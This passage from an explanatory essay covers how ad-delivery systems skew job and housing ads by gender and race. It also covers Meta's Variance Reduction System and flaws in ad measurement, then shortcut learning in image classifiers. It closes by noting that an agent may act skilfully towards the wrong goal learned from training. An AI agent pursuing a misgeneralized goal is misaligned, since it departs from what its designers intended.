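In real auctions, the rival ads change from view to view, so the results are less all-or-nothing. If the rivals' values are spread evenly between 1 and 3 cents for men and between 1.2 and 3.2 cents for women, the job ad wins 70% of views by men and 40% of views by women.

### Predicted relevance

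Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads to test whether delivery is skewed in practice. In their main test they advertised eleven kinds of job, with five pictures for each. They ran all the ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and had Facebook maximise clicks. Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, so the researchers built the audience from North Carolina voter records, taking white voters from some regions and Black voters from others so that they could infer race from location.

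The lumber job ads reached an audience that was more than 90% male and more than 70% white, while the janitor ads reached one that was more than 65% female and more than 75% Black. In the most extreme cases, supermarket cashier ads went to an audience that was 85% female and taxi ads to one that was 75% Black. The ads ran side by side, so they faced the same competition for the same people. That competition could make all the audiences more male or more female, but it could not explain the differences between them, which must come from how Facebook treated the ads' content.

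Before running job ads, the researchers looked for the source of such skew with simpler ads. They ran one ad for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics, without targeting either by gender. The bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75% male and the cosmetics ad's was over 90% female. The picture accounted for most of the difference. When they swapped the pictures partway through, the audiences reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often men and women clicked.

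To test whether Facebook was analysing the pictures automatically, before anyone had reacted to the ads, Ali and colleagues made pictures of stereotypically male and female subjects 98% transparent. People saw a white square, but the file still contained the picture. When the ads targeted all American adults, those with hidden "male" pictures reached an audience about 60% male, compared with about 45% for hidden "female" pictures. The visible versions reached similar audiences.

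This is strong evidence of automatic classification, and it also separates two kinds of skew. Men can't prefer one white square to another, so the predictions for the transparent ads must have been wrong, and click records could in principle correct them. The experiment doesn't settle whether the predictions for the lumber and cashier ads were accurate. If they were, more click records would only confirm them.

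### The price of an audience

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) studied a Facebook ad for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in *Algorithmic Bias?*. The ad ran in 191 countries and targeted both men and women aged 18 or over. Men accounted for 2.53 million views and women for 1.98 million, and the gap was widest between the ages of 25 and 44. Yet women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it (0.167% against 0.131%).

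Women's click rate was not lower than men's, which suggests that Facebook hadn't simply learned that women weren't interested. Women also didn't see fewer ads in countries that ranked worse on the World Bank's measures of their education, employment and legal equality. Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that women were probably more expensive to reach. Facebook's guidance to advertisers suggested bidding about 5 cents more per click for women on average, and the premium was largest for those aged 25 to 44. One possible reason is that women's clicks were worth more to shops. At one online retailer, women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men to put something in their basket. The careers website set the same maximum bid for everyone, so it presumably lost more of the auctions for women.

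The click rates don't rule out a difference in predicted interest between women and men. If showing the ad to women costs more, Facebook shows it to them mainly when it predicts an unusually high chance of a click. The women who saw the ad may therefore have been more interested than women in general, and the average woman might have been no more likely to click than the average man. This would still fit the price explanation. Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on rival bids suggestive because they couldn't see the auctions.

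Ali and colleagues tested the role of price more directly by running one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50 and changing nothing else. The audience was over 55% male at very low budgets and under 45% male at high ones. An employer with little to spend may therefore reach proportionally fewer women, even if its ad appeals to both sexes equally.

The careers ad also reached more men than women in smaller tests on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter. On Google, women clicked more often than men (1.71% against 0.97%) but got only 36% of the views. On Instagram, women got about 15% of the views and men clicked more often, so price and predicted interest may both have reduced women's share.

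Lambrecht and Tucker tried the obvious remedy, which is to run separate campaigns for men and women, each with its own budget. Facebook rejected the ad because its rules, which cited federal law on employment discrimination, didn't allow job-related ads to exclude either sex. A retailer could still target women, and so raise the price of showing them ads, but an employer couldn't use the same tool to offset that increase.

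### Jobs with the same qualifications

A platform might answer that it shows lumber jobs to the people most qualified for them. American law lets employers take genuine occupational qualifications into account, so this could be a legal defence. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed an audit that would test it. They ran ads in pairs, for similar jobs at companies with different workforces, to the same audience at the same time:

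- Delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more than half were women.
- Software engineers at Nvidia, where women held perhaps 14% of technical jobs, and at Netflix, where they held 35%.
- Sales staff at a car dealer and at a jeweller. Nationally, women held 17.9% of such jobs at car dealers and 62% at jewellers.

On Facebook, with conversions as the objective, all nine tests (three pairs of ads, each shown to three audiences) found a significant skew that matched the existing workforces. For example, more women saw the Netflix ad than the Nvidia ad. On LinkedIn, only one of nine tests found a significant difference, which was barely significant and in the opposite direction to the one expected. The chance of getting at least one such result by luck in nine tests is about one in three.

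The LinkedIn result is less certain than the Facebook one because some of the samples were small and LinkedIn hid the location of 31–43% of the ads' viewers, which the researchers needed to infer gender. But the jeweller and car dealer ads differed so sharply on Facebook that a skew of that size would have been hard to miss on LinkedIn.

Imana and colleagues then repeated the Facebook tests with reach as the objective, which sets the platform to show the ad to as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but at least two of the three tests for each type of job still showed a significant skew. Employers can apparently reduce the skew, but not remove it, by choosing a different objective.

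The audit makes qualifications an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out interest. Women may really be more likely to click on an Instacart ad than a Domino's one. In that case Facebook's predictions would be accurate, and they would also help keep each company's workforce as it is. Log loss measures how accurate the predictions are, so lowering it wouldn't settle whether that effect is legally or morally acceptable.

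Facebook's public position changed as the evidence accumulated. When the US housing department sued it in 2019, the company said there was "no evidence" that its delivery system discriminated. Two years later, a spokesman said Facebook had taken "meaningful steps" on discrimination in ads and was working with regulators, academics and civil rights groups (quoted in The Swaddle's *Men, Women See Different Job Listings on Facebook Due to Algorithm Bias*).

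In 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta discriminated by sex in showing job ads. The evidence came from Global Witness, a British campaign group, which had paid Facebook to run ads for real vacancies with neutral wording and pictures. France's Defender of Rights, the national equality body, reached a similar conclusion later that year. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, described the Dutch case in an October 2026 interview with the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*.

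### Meta's Variance Reduction System

In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in housing ads and agreed to change how it delivers them. The result is the Variance Reduction System. It compares the people who see an ad with its eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days. If $e_g$ is group $g$'s share of all ad views in the eligible audience, and $d_g$ is its share of this ad's views, then

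$$\text{variance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|.$$

Variance here means roughly the fraction of an ad's views that would have to move between groups to match the split in the eligible audience's views, rather than the usual statistical measure. If men and women each get half of the eligible audience's views, but 60% of an ad's views go to women, the variance is 10%.

As an ad runs, the system measures this gap, and a machine-learning module raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for each potential viewer to close it. The module doesn't receive any individual's race or gender, but Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes to measure the gap. In the job example, the system would have to multiply the bid for women by more than 1.1 to beat the rival ads. The predicted click rates would stay at 1.2% and 1.0%, because Meta added a second criterion alongside expected clicks without changing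 the click model.

Even in the simple example, such a correction gets the employer fewer views and clicks for its money. If the employer pays what each view is worth to the next-best advertiser, $20 buys 1,000 views by men and 12 clicks. Split equally between men and women, the same $20 buys about 950 views and 10.5 clicks. An employer that cares only about clicks would prefer the all-male audience, but one that wants to reach everybody may think the loss worthwhile.

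Under the settlement's targets, the variance must be no more than 10% for gender in 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views, and for estimated race in 81% of them. Guidehouse, an outside consultancy, reviews Meta's figures every four months. Meta pays Guidehouse, subject to the department's consent. Guidehouse works from totals that Meta supplies, so it can confirm the arithmetic but can do little to check the underlying counts.

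Imana and colleagues find three weaknesses in these terms. First, the targets count views rather than people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times gets a perfect score. Second, they count every ad equally, whatever its size. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views, so Meta could in theory meet the race target while leaving most views uncorrected, though there is no evidence that it does. Third, Meta can meet the targets by showing an ad to fewer people in the favoured group rather than to more people in the other.

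The baseline also leaves in place any skew in advertising as a whole. If women make up half of an eligible audience but get only 45% of its ad views overall, the system corrects a more skewed ad towards 45% rather than 50%.

Imana and colleagues tested the system by running 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as hair care, golf and university courses. They labelled one ad in each pair as housing, which switches the system on. In all 18 tests of race, the system reduced the variance from above 10% to below 10%, and in 15 of them to below 5%. The variance for gender had little room to improve, because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the system.

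These figures somewhat overstate how well the system works. Outsiders can't see the eligible audience's true shares, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the audiences of the ads that had the system switched on. Those ads' audiences will naturally be close to their own average. The tests therefore show that the system succeeds in making the audiences of different ads more alike, but they can't show whether it brings them to the eligible audience's true shares.

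The system also reduced the average number of people an ad reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. Four of six tests with the hair-care ad showed levelling down, where both groups saw the ad less. Meta passes the higher cost on to advertisers without telling them.

Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where the settlement's targets don't apply, but the effect there seems much weaker. Black users made up 43–44% of the hair-care ad's audience with the housing label and 55–60% with a job or credit label, which is close to the 60–65% with no label. This test used one ad and three audiences, so the result may not hold generally, but it suggests the system may work poorly for the kind of ad the earlier audits examined.

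Using a simpler method, the researchers divided a $20 budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and ran a separate campaign for each group. This generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal views, and most employers couldn't do this themselves because they don't know the race of their audience. Meta could do it for them with the estimates it already makes.

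### People who would have bought anyway

A shoe seller may not mind who sees its ads, as long as the ads sell shoes. It picks conversions as its objective, and the platform looks for people who are likely to buy after seeing the ad. But the seller wants extra sales, meaning purchases that wouldn't have happened without the ad.

Suppose the shop can show its ad to 10,000 regular customers or 10,000 newcomers:

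| Group | Buy without the ad | Buy with the ad | Sales after seeing the ad | Sales the ad caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customers | 10% | 10.5% | 1,050 | 50 |
| Newcomers | 1% | 3% | 300 | 200 |

A system that maximises predicted conversions shows the ad to regular customers, because their predicted conversion rate is 10.5%, compared with 3% for newcomers. If the platform credits the ad with every purchase that follows it, the campaign looks excellent, with 1,050 sales. But showing the ad to newcomers would have brought four times as many extra sales as showing it to regular customers. More purchase records make both estimates more precise, but the system still picks the wrong group.

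The shop doesn't know how many people would have bought without the ad, and it can't find out by comparing people who saw the ad with people who didn't. If only the regular customers see it, 10.5% of them buy, compared with 1% of the newcomers. The ad then seems to raise the purchase rate by 9.5 percentage points, which is 19 times its true effect of 0.5 points.

The usual solution is a lift test, in which the platform randomly withholds the ad from some of the people it would otherwise target. The two groups are then alike apart from the ad, so any difference in sales beyond chance is due to it. A precise estimate requires large groups, however. With 10,000 regular customers in each group, the ad's effect of 0.5 points has a standard error of 0.43 points, so the shop could hardly distinguish it from zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take about 180,000 people in each group.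 More data therefore helps to measure the ad's effect, provided the platform deliberately withholds the ad from some people.

Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, used randomised experiments at Facebook to test non-experimental estimates of each campaign's effect. They made these estimates by comparing people who had and hadn't seen the ads, with standard statistical corrections for differences between the groups. The estimates often failed to match the experimental results, even with detailed data on users' characteristics and behaviour. A follow-up, *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023), covered several hundred experiments and used machine learning to make the corrections, but the typical estimate was still far too high. The platform selects who sees an ad partly by how likely they are to respond, and the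 recorded data evidently don't capture enough of that selection to correct for it.

Attributed sales are sometimes a good measure of the sales that ads cause. A new company with no existing customers would have sold almost nothing without its ads, so the ads caused nearly every sale attributed to them. The gap between attributed sales and sales caused by ads should be widest for well-known brands and for ads aimed at people who have already put something in their basket.

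### Comparing two ads

Platforms offer A/B tests to advertisers who want to know which of two ads works better. In *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, Braun and Schwartz (2024) argue that the delivery system goes on optimising during these tests, showing each ad to the people it predicts will respond to that ad. The two ads can therefore reach different kinds of people, whereas in a randomised experiment similar people would see each one. Braun and Schwartz call this "divergent delivery" and demonstrate it with a test they ran on a major platform.

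Divergent delivery can make the worse ad look better. Suppose running enthusiasts click on shoe ad A 4% of the time and on ad B 3.5% of the time, while for everyone else the rates are 1% and 0.8%. If enthusiasts make up 20% of A's audience and 60% of B's, A's overall click rate is 1.6% and B's is 2.4%, so the advertiser drops A even though it does better with both groups. A longer test would make the advertiser more confident in the wrong conclusion.

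Whether this matters depends on what the advertiser plans to do. If it will run the winning ad on the same platform, with the same targeting, it may reasonably care about the combined effect of the ad and the audience the platform finds for it. But it misreads the test if it concludes that people prefer B's picture and puts that picture on a billboard. In *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?*, a summary for marketers, Braun and Schwartz (2025) object to presenting such results as if they came from balanced experiments, not to the tests themselves. In *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) describe the same mistake in academic marketing research, which increasingly relies on these tools.

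*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) uses large datasets to defend Meta's experiments. It reports that Meta's lift tests give valid causal results, and that advertisers can reduce divergent delivery in A/B tests enough for meaningful comparisons without disrupting normal marketing practice. Brett Gordon, who co-wrote both of the comparisons with randomised experiments, is also a co-author of this paper. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are largely discussing different tests. A lift test compares an ad with no ad, and random assignment protects that comparison even if the platform picks its audience carefully. An A/B test has no group without ads, and its comparison is only as good as the match between the two audiences. If advertisers must take steps to make the audiences match,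 they can't use an A/B test with the ordinary settings to find out which ad people prefer.

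## Image recognition: labels, backgrounds and textures

An ad platform's click model learns from what viewers did, whereas an image classifier usually learns from labels that record people's judgements of what each picture shows. The trained classifier reproduces those judgements on similar pictures, but it may rely on parts of the picture that nobody meant it to use.

### What cross-entropy rewards

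A classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}.$$

Image classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to the class the annotator recorded. This extends the log loss from click prediction from two outcomes to many. With unlimited data, the best-scoring model for a given kind of picture therefore gives each class a probability equal to the share of those pictures that carry its label.

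Suppose a photograph shows a desk with a computer, a monitor and a keyboard. A model gives "monitor" a probability of 60%, "desktop computer" 30% and "keyboard" 10%. If the annotator recorded "desktop computer", the loss is $-\log 0.3$, or about 1.20. If the annotator recorded "monitor", the loss is about 0.51. All three answers are true, but the loss depends only on the probability given to the recorded one. If 70% of such desk scenes are labelled "desktop computer", a model that minimises the average loss learns to rank that answer first.

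As with the vaccination surveys, more data averages out careless mistakes but not consistent ones. If annotators mislabel one zebra in ten at random, a model with enough examples will still rank "zebra" as the most likely label. If they label nearly every school bus a "passenger car", the model will learn to do the same.

### One label for a crowded desk

ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition for more than a decade, has 1,000 classes and one label per picture. Its builders searched the internet for pictures of each class and asked annotators whether each picture showed it. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) point out that a label that looks plausible on its own can look wrong next to the alternatives. One picture labelled "quill" shows a feather boa. Some classes are near-duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

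Beyer and colleagues collected new labels for ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, which engineers hold out of training to measure accuracy, and let annotators approve several labels for one picture. About 29% of the relabelled pictures either contained several objects or fitted several synonymous classes. For these pictures, a model that could identify every correct label, but not which one ImageNet had recorded, would have to guess among them. On the class "desktop computer", guessing this way would match ImageNet's label 29.9% of the time, because most of the pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Two of the best models then available matched it 71.1% of the time.

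*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ImageNet label typically reflects the search term that found the picture, and often doesn't name the most prominent object. This weakens one harmless explanation for part of the gap, which is that the labels tend to name the most prominent object and a model beats a random guesser by doing the same.

In these results, models also average out careless labelling mistakes. Two models agreed with the new labels about 90.5% of the time, slightly more often than ImageNet's own labels did (90.0%). In another test, Beyer and colleagues deleted the tenth of the training pictures whose labels disagreed with a strong model's predictions. After 900 passes through the remaining data, ResNet-50, a standard network, agreed with the new labels 83.3% of the time, compared with 81.6% when it had trained on all the pictures.

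Volkov and colleagues have since relabelled the validation pictures from scratch. They find that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including the 3.8% of pictures that show none of the 1,000 classes, and that a third of the pictures need more than one label. That share is more than twice what Beyer and colleagues' labels imply, largely because of the instructions given to annotators. Volkov and colleagues first told annotators to mark every object they could find, which led them to zoom in on things like a passer-by's socks in a picture of a fountain. The team later limited the task to objects that stand out at first sight.

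The corrected labels barely changed the score of EVA-02, the most accurate of the classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels, but they raised GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model that accepts pictures, by five points. The difference is clearest on pictures with a single correct label:

| Pictures with one correct label | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original label right | 96.9% | 80.9% |
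| Original label wrong | 35.6% | 46.1% |

EVA-02 is much better where the original labels are right and worse where they are wrong, as we would expect if it had learned the annotators' consistent mistakes. The second row is less conclusive than it looks, because these pictures are hard for every model and because annotators in the latest round of checking could see suggestions from language models, which may have shifted the new labels towards those models' answers.

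### A duck on a lawn

Even with perfect labels, a classifier can rely on the wrong part of the picture. Suppose it has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the two are equally common. The birds are often small or half hidden, so the visible part of the bird indicates the right class in 90% of photographs, while the background, water or land, indicates it in 95%. Within each class, the two cues are wrong independently.

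The log-odds of a class are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the other class. Under these assumptions the log-odds from the two cues simply add up:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{waterbird})}{P(\text{landbird})} = \pm\log\frac{0.90}{0.10} \pm \log\frac{0.95}{0.05} = \pm 2.20 \pm 2.94.$$

Each sign is positive if that cue points to a waterbird and negative otherwise. If a duck stands on a lawn, the bird contributes +2.20 and the lawn −2.94. The total is −0.75, so the best-scoring model gives "landbird" a probability of 68%. It follows the background whenever the cues conflict:

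| Cues the model uses | Average loss | Accuracy overall | Usual setting | Wrong setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird only | 0.325 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Background only | 0.199 | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0.119 | 95% | 100% | 0% |

The designers presumably want the model in the first row, which has the highest loss. The background is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in training but that the designers didn't intend the system to use. The best-scoring model also uses the bird, but only to adjust its confidence, so its answers are the same as if it had ignored the bird.

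More photographs from the same source confirm this choice. In a sample of 50, the cues conflict in about seven photographs, and there is roughly a one-in-six chance that the bird is the correct cue in most of them, in which case a model fitted to the sample would follow the bird. In a sample of 1,000, with about 140 conflicts, that chance falls to a few in a million. A model trained on 50 photographs is therefore more likely to label the duck on the lawn correctly than one trained on a million.

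Adding more varied photographs can change what the best-scoring model relies on. Suppose the designers have a million photographs and add some in which the setting has nothing to do with the bird, so the background matches only half the time. Once they have added more than 125,000, the background is right less than 90% of the time across the whole collection, and the best-scoring model follows the bird instead. Adding nine million more photographs of the original kind would not have caused this switch. The switch lowers accuracy on the original kind of photograph from 95% to 90%.

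### When more of the same data can help

If the bird alone were always enough to determine the label, the best-scoring model could ignore the background and be right in every setting. A model that still got ducks on lawns wrong would have been trained on too few photographs or for too short a time, and more data from the same source could help.

The test is therefore whether the shortcut carries information that the intended cue lacks. With cross-entropy, this information has an exact size, known as the conditional mutual information. If $H$ is the lowest average loss that a model can reach with the cues listed after the bar, then

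$$I(\text{label};\, \text{background} \mid \text{bird}) = H(\text{label} \mid \text{bird}) - H(\text{label} \mid \text{bird, background}).$$

In the example, this is 0.325 − 0.119 = 0.206. If the bird cue were perfect, the difference would be zero, because the bird alone would already bring the loss to zero.

The cue has to be perfect for the network itself. If the network can't tell a distant duck from a distant pigeon, the background still adds information, even if an ornithologist could tell them apart. The formula also uses the recorded label, which can be wrong. If annotators glance at a duck on a lawn and write "landbird", the background helps to predict their mistakes, even for a network that recognises every species.

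### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset much like this example. They pasted photographs of birds onto pictures of water or land, and about 95% of the birds of each class got the matching background. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. They were mainly interested in methods that protect the worst-served group, but they also trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, to minimise the average loss:

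| Ordinary training | Average accuracy, new pictures | Worst group, training pictures | Worst group, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to completion | 97.3% | 100% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Stopped early | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |

The network in the first row labelled every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but it correctly labelled only some new pictures of this kind. The other two networks couldn't fit every training picture, so they fit the larger groups instead of the rare one. Even getting all 56 wrong would lower training accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points.

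Maier, Maier and David proposed stopping training early when the objective is a poor proxy for what the designers want. On the Waterbirds dataset, early stopping made the unwanted behaviour much worse. The network evidently learned to use the background before it learned to use the birds, so stopping early left it relying more on the background.

In Waterbirds, unlike in the duck example, the species of the bird determines its label, so a network that could recognise every bird could label every image without using the background. Cross-entropy therefore doesn't reward the shortcut in the limit, and more data of the same kind should help.

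### Larger samples and better mixtures

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, provide evidence on this point. They trained networks on random subsets of Waterbirds and similar datasets, with the classes balanced as far as possible and the number of training steps fixed. The table gives accuracy on the worst-served group:

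| Dataset and shortcut | 5% of the data | 10% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | 44.7% | 40.5% | 58.2% | 67.3% |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 55.4% | 58.5% | 73.8% | 75.4% |
| City and country cars, background | 21.6% | 32.4% | 44.8% | 48.8% |
| City and country cars, nearby object | 44.4% | 48.8% | 52.0% | 49.2% |
| City and country cars, both | 6.4% | 8.8% | 16.8% | 22.4% |
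| Blond hair, gender | 47.2% | 75.6% | 58.9% | 73.3% |

More data of the same kind generally helped, as expected when the intended cue is visible and reliable. The 5% Waterbirds sample contains only about six waterbirds on land, while the 60% sample contains all 56. The hair results rise and fall by more than 15 points, so individual figures are not very reliable. Results for the cars with nearby objects barely improved. Even samples balanced between all four groups reached only 53–62% on that dataset, so the type of car may be hard for the network to recognise.

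On Waterbirds, the mix of training pictures mattered more for worst-group accuracy than the number of them. A sample of about 240 pictures, split as evenly as possible between the four groups, gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.0%, while a random sample of nearly 2,900 gave 67.3%. Because of how they were selected, both samples contained essentially the same 56 waterbirds on land, so the extra 2,600 or so pictures seem to have made the network worse at the rare cases. They did improve average performance, which is what the objective measures, raising average accuracy from 92.2% to 97.3%.

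### Why networks learn the background first

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, tracked a ResNet-50's outputs for whole pictures, birds alone and backgrounds alone as it trained on Waterbirds. Its outputs for backgrounds settled much sooner than its outputs for birds.

They also derive a condition under which this happens. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training pictures in which the shortcut matches the label, and let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the shortcut and the intended cue. The shortcut dominates early training if

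$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c.$$

With a 95% match, the background needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the bird to meet the condition. With a 75% match, it has to be twice as strong, and with a 50% match no strength is enough. While the condition holds, the expected loss early in training on rare groups, such as waterbirds on land, is above $\log 2$ (about 0.69), the loss from giving both classes a probability of 50%.

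The condition depends on the proportion of matching pictures, not their number. Ten times as many photographs from the same source would leave it unchanged, while a more varied collection would lower $\alpha$. The proof applies to a simplified model of very wide networks, and Fazla and Hashemi don't define strength in a way that can be measured in advance, so the formula is more useful for explaining the pattern than for predicting it.

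Some networks eventually rely less on the shortcut. In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) put coloured borders around small pictures of ten kinds of object, with one colour for each kind, and varied how often the colour was right. They then tested a small network on pictures without borders:

| Border colour right in training | Accuracy without borders |
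|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

When the border predicted the label perfectly in training, the network did no better than guessing among ten classes. The objects carried no information that the border lacked, so learning about them would not have lowered the loss further. No amount of such data could show which of the two cues the designers meant. The same problem arises for agents that learn the wrong goal. When the border was 95% reliable, it failed often enough for the network to learn a good deal about the objects.

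Truong and Truong's explanation is less convincing than their experiment. They argue that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, slowly pushes a network from a shortcut with large weights to a proper solution with smaller ones. But elsewhere they say the shortcut has the smaller weights. On the bordered pictures, their prediction of how long the change takes failed, and accuracy without borders was highest under the weakest penalties. On Waterbirds they saw no change, and worst-group accuracy stayed below 10% whatever the penalty.

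### A cat with an elephant's skin

A shortcut can also be part of the object itself. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, using software that copies the texture of one picture onto another. They showed these to people and to four convolutional neural networks, then the standard design for image recognition. They did not instruct the people to favour either shape or texture.

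Counting only answers that matched the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks mostly chose the texture. ResNet-50 chose the shape 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

Texture predicts ImageNet labels well. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects. The correct label was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

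They then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the shapes but made the textures useless for telling classes apart. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. The network, the loss and the number of pictures were unchanged, so the change came from the contents of the pictures. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, however, its first answer was right only 60.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on the original pictures.

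Texture therefore seems to carry information that shape lacks, at least as this network learned to use shape. By the test above, training on more ordinary ImageNet pictures shouldn't remove the preference for texture. Shape is useful too. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on both sets of pictures and then tuned it on ordinary ones. It reached 76.7% accuracy, slightly better than the usual version, and was also better at locating objects in another dataset.

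Whether texture counts as a shortcut depends on what the designers intended. An elephant's skin is a good sign of an elephant, unlike a lawn under a bird. ImageNet contains no cats with elephant skin, so its labels don't determine how a classifier should label one. A preference for texture matters when engineers use the network on sketches, silhouettes or distorted pictures, where texture is missing or misleading. The network trained on repainted pictures did better on every distortion that Geirhos and colleagues tried except blurring.

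### Small objects in the corner

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and fill much of the frame with it. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) found that objects in ImageNet are mostly near the centre and take up about half of the picture on average. To test the effects of changing this, they cut objects out of pictures and filled the gaps with software. They pasted the objects back at various sizes, in either the centre or the top right corner, onto the original background or one from a different picture.

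A ResNet-50 that was right on 76.1% of ordinary pictures gave these results:

| Object's share of the picture | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, other background | Corner, other background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 65.9% | 64.2% | 46.6% | 46.6% |
| 1/16 | 38.6% | 32.5% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The object's position had little effect, but its size had a large one, and the background mattered more for smaller objects. Changing the background lowered accuracy by 19 points for the larger objects in the centre and by 30 points for the smaller ones. We would expect this from the duck example. If a smaller bird indicates the correct label only 70% of the time, its log-odds drop from 2.20 to 0.85, while the background's stay at 2.94.

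Poor resolution can't fully explain why objects were recognised less often in the pasted pictures, because the same tiny objects were recognised more than four times as often on their own backgrounds. Still, the pasted pictures are artificial, and an object squeezed into a sixteenth of a small picture would be hard for anyone to recognise.

Training on altered copies of the pictures, a common way to add variety, raised accuracy for the small objects on other backgrounds from 8.7% to 13.2% when they were in the centre, but lowered it from 7.0% to 4.5% when they were in the corner. Variety helps when it includes the kind of change the system will meet, and these alterations apparently did not cover small objects in corners.

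### Larger and more varied collections

Many current models learn from far larger and more varied collections than ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues cut more than 96,000 labelled objects out of ImageNet's validation images and tested models on the cutouts alone. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% on whole images to 58.0% on the cutouts. Gemma 4, a multimodal language model, fell from 75.4% to 59.7%, slightly ahead of EVA-02. They attribute the difference to Gemma's more diverse training data. However, many of the cutouts show small background objects, and training a model to name one object per image does little to teach it to recognise these. When the cutouts included as much of the surroundings as possible without another labelled object, EVA-02 was ahead again, by 77.8% to 65.8%.

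The results were similar for drawings, toys and other stylised objects. The three language models scored 1 to 2 points lower on these objects than on all pictures with one correct label, while the classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels scored 4 to 10 points lower. Most of those classifiers were still more accurate than the language models.

These comparisons can't separate the effect of a collection's size from that of its variety, or either from the effect of the objective. Models trained on captions or other text differ from ordinary classifiers in what the loss rewards. On pictures where identifying the object requires reading a word, such as the name on a packet, the text-trained models scored 9 to 16 points above their usual level, while one standard classifier scored 7 points below its own. A caption often repeats the words in a picture, so learning to read them can lower the loss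 much more when a model is trained on captions than when it is trained on labels such as "packet".

Fatima and colleagues' results are mixed on whether larger training collections help. ConvNeXt did best of the three networks in their main comparison, and it had first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. They credit its training on altered pictures, but the larger collection could also be the reason. Another network had first trained with CLIP, a method that learns from pictures with captions, and then on ImageNet. It reached 81.9% on ordinary pictures but only 7.2% on pictures with a small central object on another background, slightly worse than the plain ResNet-50. It may have learned little about small objects from the broad CLIP collection, or the later training on ImageNet may have restored its reliance on backgrounds.

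The test sets used to measure robustness also seem to contain labelling errors. Volkov and colleagues took pictures to which two strong but different models gave the same label, and counted how often the recorded label differed from theirs. This happened in 5% to 15% of cases in six test sets derived from ImageNet, compared with 2% to 5% for comparable ImageNet pictures under the corrected labels. They treat the excess as a minimum estimate of labelling errors. That assumes the two models are as reliable on the derived sets as on ImageNet, which is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose creators chose pictures because classifiers get them wrong. Some of the apparent labelling errors there may be mistakes that both models share.

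## When different goals fit the same training data

The network that learned from pictures whose coloured borders always matched the label did no better than chance once the borders were gone, although every label in its training data was correct. Agents, which take a series of actions to earn a reward, can go wrong in the same way. An agent that relies on the wrong cue can do more than guess wrongly, because it may still act skilfully towards the wrong goal.

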